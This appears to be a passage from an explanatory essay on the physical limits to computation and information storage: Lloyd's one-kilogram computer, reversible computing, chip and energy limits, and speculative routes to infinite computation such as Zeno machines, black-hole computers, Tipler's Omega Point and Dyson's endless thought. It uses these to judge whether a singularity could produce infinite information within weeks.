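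(4π/3) ρ (ct)³

bits, where ρ is the number of bits per unit of volume. At one bit per atom in diamond, a step that lasts a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) can involve about 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. A step a thousand times shorter can involve only about 20 bits.

A series of ever shorter rounds of improvement therefore reaches physical limits long before it reaches infinity. In the four-week schedule, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, the 55th doubling would have to take less time than light takes to cross a three-centimetre chip.

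The same geometry limits expansion. Machines that spread out from the Earth in every direction at the speed of light would fill a volume of

V = (4π/3) c³t³

after time t, so each doubling of the volume takes 26% longer than the one before. Sandberg concludes that growth based on physical resources must eventually slow to this pace, even with space travel. After four weeks, the sphere would have a radius of about 4,850 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It would contain all the planets but reach less than a fiftieth of the way to the nearest star.

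By the surface-area formula, a sphere of that size can hold at most 9 × 10⁹⁹ bits. Reaching that limit would take a black hole with the mass of more than 200 billion Suns. If the sphere contained only the mass of the solar system, the Bekenstein bound would limit it to about 4 × 10⁸⁸ bits. So under accepted physics, the machines could not hold an infinite amount of information four weeks after they started, whatever they had discovered about intelligence.

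Unlimited growth seems impossible even over unlimited time. The expansion of the universe appears to be speeding up, which carries distant matter permanently out of reach. *Universal Limits on Computation* argues that if this continues, any civilisation can perform only a finite amount of computation, even if it lasts forever. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a limit on how much computation the universe has performed so far. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), he found that it may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits.

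### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd's best-known calculation, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000), concerns what physics would allow for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

Lloyd calculated the speed from the Margolus–Levitin theorem. If all of the laptop's mass were converted to energy for computing, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. For the memory, he calculated how many states a litre of pure light would have at that energy, and got 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. This is far below the Bekenstein bound for a litre. Including other kinds of particle would raise the memory figure only slightly. The laptop's contents would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares them to "a little piece of the Big Bang".

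Recalculating from Lloyd's formulas gives the same results, apart from two slips. A caption gives the time light takes to cross the laptop as 10⁹ seconds instead of 10⁻⁹. His figure for how fast a square metre of surface could radiate away erroneous bits is six times too high. He seems to have counted all six faces of a litre cube in this rate and then multiplied by the area of one face, so the total is still right. His figure for the laptop's speed uses the rate for flipping between two states. At the rate for long sequences of states, the speed would be about 2.7 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, which is half as fast, a difference of only one doubling.

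The laptop could never run like this in practice. It would have to get rid of its errors as heat, and even with only one error in ten billion operations, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun. Converting its entire mass to energy would supply that much power for less than a quarter of a nanosecond. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone could reach these limits.

Lloyd also considers squeezing the kilogram into a black hole, about 10⁻²⁷ metres across. Signals would cross it almost instantly, so it could run long chains of steps that each depend on the last. It would perform the same number of operations per second as before, but its memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, less than five petabytes. It would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute at all.

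His estimate for ordinary matter is more relevant. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each held one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Sandberg also gives 10¹⁵ changes per second as the maximum, because faster switching would take enough energy to break chemical bonds. He notes that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly.

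Even this machine would have a severe heat problem. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the one-kilogram machine would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Moving data in and out would also be slow. At a trillion bits per second, reading a memory of just 10²³ bits once would take about 3,000 years.

### Computing without erasing

A computer can in principle avoid the heat problem. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation in reversible steps, which lose no information and so have no minimum heat under Landauer's principle. It runs the program forwards while recording every step, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record.

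Even with reversible computing, a machine could not produce infinite information. It would exceed the limits on storage if it kept all its results, and it would need infinite energy to erase them. The machine could clear a result without releasing heat if it could recompute that result from data it still held, but this doesn't apply to random bits or to measurements from outside. Even if it could recompute every result, it would need to perform infinitely many steps in a finite time.

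In practice, reversible machines would produce heat as well. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed an imaginary computer made of frictionless billiard balls, which would run forever on its initial energy. But Bennett calculated that the changing gravity of turbulent gas on nearby stars would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting such errors means erasing them, which produces heat.

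In *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley (2020) calculated how much speed reversible designs could gain. A computer can lose heat only through its surface. If every operation produces a fixed amount of heat, as in ordinary computers, total speed can grow only in proportion to the surface area A, and most of the inside of a large machine has to stay idle. In the best reversible designs, the heat per operation is proportional to the speed at which each part runs. If a machine of volume V performs N operations per second, that speed is proportional to N/V, so the total heat produced per second is proportional to N²/V. The surface can shed heat only in proportion to A, so N can grow only in proportion to √(AV).

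If a machine's radius increased from 1 metre to 100 metres, its volume would grow a millionfold, but an ordinary computer could become only 10,000 times faster and a reversible one 100,000 times faster. Reversible computing would therefore be a big improvement for large machines, but heat would still be a problem.

### How much room the limits leave

The AI researchers Toby Walsh and Roman Yampolskiy have both cited physical limits in arguments about the singularity, as *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) describes. Yampolskiy adds that limits on software may be even bigger obstacles. Physical limits rule out infinite growth but are only a weak objection to very large growth. Sandberg writes that the limits on storage are very wide and that "at most they preclude infinite information storage". Hutter likewise expects physics to prevent a true singularity but thinks we are still enormously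 far from the limits.

The table shows how large the distance is, starting from 10¹⁵ operations per second, the lower estimate for the brain. It compares different kinds of operations, so only large differences mean much.

| Machine | Operations per second | Doublings above the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, lower estimate | 10¹⁵ | 0 |
| One-gigawatt data centre with 2023 chips | 2 × 10²² | 24 |
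| The same, at the estimated limit for conventional chips | 5 × 10²⁴ | 32 |
| The same, at Landauer's limit, erasing one bit per operation | 3 × 10²⁹ | 48 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 10⁴⁰ | 83 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 119 |
| The Sun's mass at Lloyd's limit | 10⁸¹ | 219 |

Going from the brain's processing speed to Lloyd's limit for one kilogram of matter requires about 119 doublings. At one doubling every two years, this would take almost 240 years. At one every two weeks, it would take about four and a half years. To finish in four weeks, machines would have to double their speed every 5.6 hours. Exponential growth would therefore reach even the most extreme limits fairly soon, but the 119 doublings would multiply speed by 5 × 10³⁵, and even a tiny fraction of that increase would be an enormous explosion by human standards.

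Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. The inward explosion ends when the matter has become the best computer physics allows. The speed of light limits the pace of the outward explosion, which ends when the machines have used all the matter they can reach. Moving from one kilogram to the mass of the Sun adds about 100 doublings, but the machines would have to travel to the Sun and take it apart.

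### Which limits would bind within weeks

Other limits would stop growth much sooner. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional silicon chips can become by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them, and replace current that leaks through them. Reliable switching probably takes ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum, and a simple 4-bit operation switches at least 30 transistors. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ such operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. The estimate is rough, with a range of 3 × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁸ operations per joule for switching alone.

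Chip efficiency had been doubling about every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would reach the limit in the 2040s. If the trend has held since 2023, efficiency can still improve by a factor of about 90. The estimate excludes reversible chips, which could go beyond this limit, but engineers would have to redesign the circuits substantially.

Sandberg was much more optimistic about cost. He looked at curves that fit past growth in computing per dollar and eventually level off. The median curve allowed a further improvement of about 20 orders of magnitude, and he put the chance of at least a 100,000-fold improvement at 95%. Gains that large are hard to reconcile with a 200-fold limit on efficiency, because electricity becomes most of the cost of running chips as they get cheaper. They would probably need a different technology from today's silicon.

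Energy would also run short. If a one-gigawatt data centre full of 2023 chips switched to the most efficient conventional chips possible, its computing power would double about 8 times. Using all the world's electricity, about 3.5 terawatts on average, would add about 12 more doublings, and capturing all the sunlight that reaches the Earth would add another 15 or 16. After about 35 doublings in all, conventional computing on Earth could not grow any further.

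Almost none of this could happen within four weeks. At the growth rate of 3.3-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's supply of AI chips grows by about 10% in four weeks. A new chip takes about three months to manufacture. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, which people in the industry considered remarkably fast. Power can take longer, and by 2025 buyers of large gas turbines often waited years for delivery. Hutter expects machines to design better factories as well as better computers, which would eventually shorten these times, but existing factories would have to produce the first of the new ones.

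For the first few weeks, the machines would have to rely mainly on better software and whatever existing computers they could get. Better software could make each operation far more useful, and the physical formulas set no simple limit on that usefulness, but the number of operations would barely change. A one-gigawatt data centre with 2023 chips performs about 6 × 10²⁸ operations in four weeks. If each operation yields a 4-bit result, the total is at most about 2 × 10²⁹ bits, however intelligent the software becomes.

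## Physical theories that would allow infinite computation

The limits on storage and speed come from physics that most physicists now accept. A few writers have looked for exceptions, some in unusual solutions of accepted theories and some in speculation beyond them. The table shows what each idea would allow if its physics were right.

| Idea | Infinite steps | Infinite stored information | Infinite knowledge | Usable from Earth within weeks |
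|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that halves the time of every step (Zeno machine) | Yes | Only with unlimited memory | Possibly, in mathematics | No known way |
| A computer orbiting a rotating black hole | Yes | Only with unlimited memory | No, a finite message per trip | No |
| A collapsing universe (Omega Point) | Yes | Yes, in the limit | Possibly | No |
| Ever slower thought in a cooling universe (Dyson) | Only over endless time | No, finite on every date | No, finite on every date | No |
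| Universes inside particles (Kurzweil) | Unknown | Possibly | Unknown | No known way |

### The Zeno machine

*Zeno machines and hypercomputation* (Potgieter, 2008) describes a machine that takes half an hour for its first step, a quarter of an hour for its second, an eighth for its third and so on. After an hour it has completed infinitely many steps. The mathematician Hermann Weyl raised the idea in 1927. Yudkowsky's series would make AI researchers similar to this machine, because its cycle times also add up to a finite total.

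A Zeno machine could answer questions that no ordinary computer can, such as the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. The Zeno machine writes a 0 on its tape, follows the program step by step, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program stops. If the tape still has a 0 after an hour, the program would run forever.

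This also gets around the limit on what a closed system can add. By dividing its steps among more and more programs, the machine could test whether every possible program halts within the same hour, and record each result on its own square of tape. No ordinary program can print the resulting sequence, so it would contain infinite algorithmic information. Much of it would be useful, because many conjectures are true exactly when a program that looks for a counterexample never halts. The machine still couldn't settle questions about the outside world that its data left open. It also couldn't answer every question about machines, since Potgieter proves that no Zeno machine can solve the halting problem for Zeno machines.

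### Thomson's lamp

In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson argued that nobody could complete infinitely many tasks in a finite time. He imagined a lamp that someone switches on after one minute, off after another half minute, on again after another quarter minute, and so on, halving the interval each time. He argued that the lamp could be neither on nor off after two minutes, because each time it was switched on it was later switched off, and vice versa.

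Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the description covers only the moments before the two minutes are up, so it doesn't determine the lamp's state afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) gives an example by John Earman and John Norton in which the final state is determined. A metal ball bounces on a metal plate, each bounce lasting half as long as the one before, and the lamp lights whenever the ball touches the plate. After two minutes the ball is at rest on the plate, so the lamp is on. If contact breaks the circuit instead, the lamp ends up off.

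The puzzle matters for a computer because someone has to read the computer's answer. Potgieter considers a program that looks for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It writes a 0, checks the next hundred numbers, replaces the 0 with a 1 if it finds a pair, and repeats. If the pairs run out, the final symbol is 0. If they never run out, the symbol keeps changing and has no defined final state, so a user who found a 0 couldn't tell whether the pairs had run out.

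Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, argues that every Zeno machine has no output without a rule that links the infinite series of steps to what comes after it. But with such a rule, someone could ask the machine for impossible results, such as whether the last digit of π is odd, when π has no last digit. Müller looked for a special rule that would work for questions like the halting problem and found none. That seems too pessimistic. The symbol in the halting program changes at most once, so it has a definite final value if marks on a tape persist until something changes them, and the rule need not cover symbols that never settle.

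The physical objections are harder to answer. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) points out that the machine relies on Newtonian physics and needs an exponentially growing range of energies. If the first step takes two weeks and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the machine would complete only 164 steps before the next one had to take less than the Planck time. At that scale, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, current theories of time probably stop working.

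### A computer outside a black hole

General relativity seems to allow a computer to complete infinitely many steps without running any faster. In this theory, the time that passes between two events depends on the route taken between them. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, a computer can run for an infinite time by its own clock, while an observer on another route receives its signals within a finite time. Physicists call these solutions Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth.

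*Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, by Etesi and Németi, describes how an observer could get the result of an infinite computation by falling into a rotating black hole. A computer orbits outside, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics, and sends a signal if it finds one. The observer falls through the outer horizon towards a second, inner horizon. In the idealised solution, signals from the computer's whole infinite future reach the observer by the time the observer gets to the inner horizon. If no signal has come by then, the axioms are consistent. For a black hole of ten million solar masses, the fall between the horizons takes a few minutes at most. A black hole with no rotation or electric charge won't work, because the observer hits its centre too soon.

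One difficulty is that in some Malament–Hogarth spacetimes the computer would need infinite fuel to follow its route. A computer orbiting a black hole avoids this, but the black hole raises the energy of incoming signals without limit as the observer nears the inner horizon, so continuous transmission would deliver infinite energy to the observer. Etesi and Németi reply that the computer only has to send one short coded signal, or none. They also cite a calculation that gravity near the inner horizon would stretch the observer by less than one part in 10⁵⁵.

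But the black hole also amplifies any other radiation that falls in. *Is Black Hole Evaporation Prediction Friendly?* (2026) gives an argument that this should make the curvature of spacetime infinite at the inner horizon, though physicists still disagree about whether the argument applies to real, evaporating black holes. According to *Black Holes Inside and Out 2024* (2024), the instability develops in roughly the time light takes to cross the black hole. For a black hole of ten million solar masses, that is a few minutes, so the inner horizon might become unstable during the fall.

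Quantum effects also limit how long the computer can run. Black holes evaporate, and one of this size would last roughly 10⁸⁸ years. Surrounding it with radiation at the same temperature could keep it from evaporating. However, Borsten and Kim note in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) that over an infinite time the computer would almost certainly meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it. They also argue that nobody can cross the inner horizon alive. Their case rests partly on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity.

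They propose a more general limit as well. An observer who accelerates hard ages less than a computer that coasts, but acceleration also makes empty space seem hot. If the observer can survive a temperature T for a time τ, the computer's elapsed time can exceed the observer's by a factor α of at most

ln α = πkTτ/ħ

The formula rules out an infinite speed-up but hardly restricts a finite one. At 300 kelvin, one second allows a speed-up factor of about e to the power 10¹⁴, although the observer would have to survive an acceleration more than 10²¹ times that of gravity on Earth.

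The computer would also need unlimited memory, because a long enough search would fill any fixed amount. Even if everything worked, the observer would learn only a finite answer and could never send it back out of the black hole. The nearest confirmed black holes are more than a thousand light-years away, so no machine built on Earth could reach one within weeks.

### Tipler's Omega Point

The physicist Frank Tipler's theory comes closest to literally infinite information. It assumes a universe that stops expanding and collapses to a final singularity after a finite time. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) calls this ending the Omega Point if no part of the universe loses contact with any other part on the way. Light would then travel around the shrinking universe infinitely many times before the end, so a clock that ticked once per circuit would tick infinitely many times.

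Tipler thinks life could use that time. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes Deutsch's summary, according to which memory, computing steps and usable energy are all unlimited even though the universe is finite in space and time. The amount of stored information would exceed any finite amount as the end approached, but there would be no moment afterwards when anyone could look back on an infinite total. Sandberg notes that the final singularity is a finite time away by an ordinary clock but never arrives in subjective time.

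Tipler's *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography* cites a proof that among the possible starting conditions for a closed universe, those that lead to an Omega Point have probability zero. Tipler believes any other ending would contradict known physics, so he concludes that intelligent life must steer the collapse by making infinitely many separate adjustments. Someone less sure of that premise could conclude instead that the universe won't end in an Omega Point.

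George Ellis and David Coule objected that the Bekenstein bound falls to zero as the universe shrinks to nothing, which leaves no room for infinite information. Tipler replied in *Genesis* that this version of the bound can't apply to a whole universe without horizons. If it did, the collapse would violate the second law of thermodynamics at energies far below the level at which physicists expect their theories to fail. This may answer the objection, but it doesn't show that the universe will collapse.

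Evidence since 1998 suggests that the universe won't collapse. That year, astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up, while Tipler's theory requires it to reverse. Dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, might change over time, as *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) points out, so a collapse remains conceivable. It would still be billions of years away, and no machine on Earth could make it happen sooner.

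### Dyson's endless thought

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that life could think forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a creature that cooled along with the universe could use less energy for each thought. It would also think more slowly and hibernate for longer and longer periods to get rid of its heat.

*Universe creation on a computer* explains how a finite supply of energy can be enough for infinite computation. Suppose the temperature falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and a creature uses energy at a rate proportional to 1/t². Its total energy use is then finite. The number of bits it can erase per unit of time is proportional to its rate of energy use divided by the temperature, which is proportional to 1/t, so the total number of bits it can erase grows without limit. This total grows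 only as the logarithm of t, so the creature does as much thinking between years 10 and 100 as between years 100 and 1,000.

In 2000 Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations with finite energy. According to *The Beginning and the End*, they argued that any sophisticated thinker must eventually erase information, which uses energy. Dyson answered that their argument might hold for digital minds but not for analog ones, which would store information in continuous quantities.

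The accelerating expansion of the universe is a more serious problem, because it fills space with faint radiation that never cools to absolute zero. At the currently measured rate of expansion, the radiation's temperature would settle at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The energy needed to erase a bit would then stop falling, and converting a kilogram of matter to energy would provide enough for only about 4 × 10⁶⁹ erasures.

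Even if Dyson was right, his proposal would not produce infinite information within weeks, because it describes only a potential infinity and works by slowing thought down.

### Finitely many states, or universes within particles

Moravec's growth equations can reach infinity, but he also argued that nothing in the real world could follow them that far. If the universe has a finite extent and a finite resolution, below which no differences exist, it has only finitely many possible states and can't support an infinite process. For example, a deterministic machine whose only memory is three bits has eight possible states, so it must return to an earlier state after at most eight steps and then repeat itself. A larger machine can go longer before repeating, but it can't produce new results forever.

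Neither assumption is certain. Space may be infinite, and nobody has shown that it has a smallest scale. But infinite space wouldn't matter within weeks, because light can reach only a limited region in that time, and the surface-area formula implies that this region has finitely many states. The formula relies on physicists' current understanding of black holes, and a better theory of gravity could change it.

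Kurzweil suggested that the resolution could be infinite if particles contained whole universes, whose own particles contained further universes, and so on. Machines could then keep moving to smaller scales and might never run out of room. To finish infinitely many steps within weeks, they would also need processes that ran faster at each smaller level.

No evidence supports the idea that particles contain smaller universes. Experiments have found no internal structure in electrons down to about 10⁻¹⁸ metres. Probing smaller distances takes more energy, and at around 10⁻³⁵ metres the energy required would probably create a black hole. Even if such universes exist, nobody knows how to send a computation into one or get the result back.
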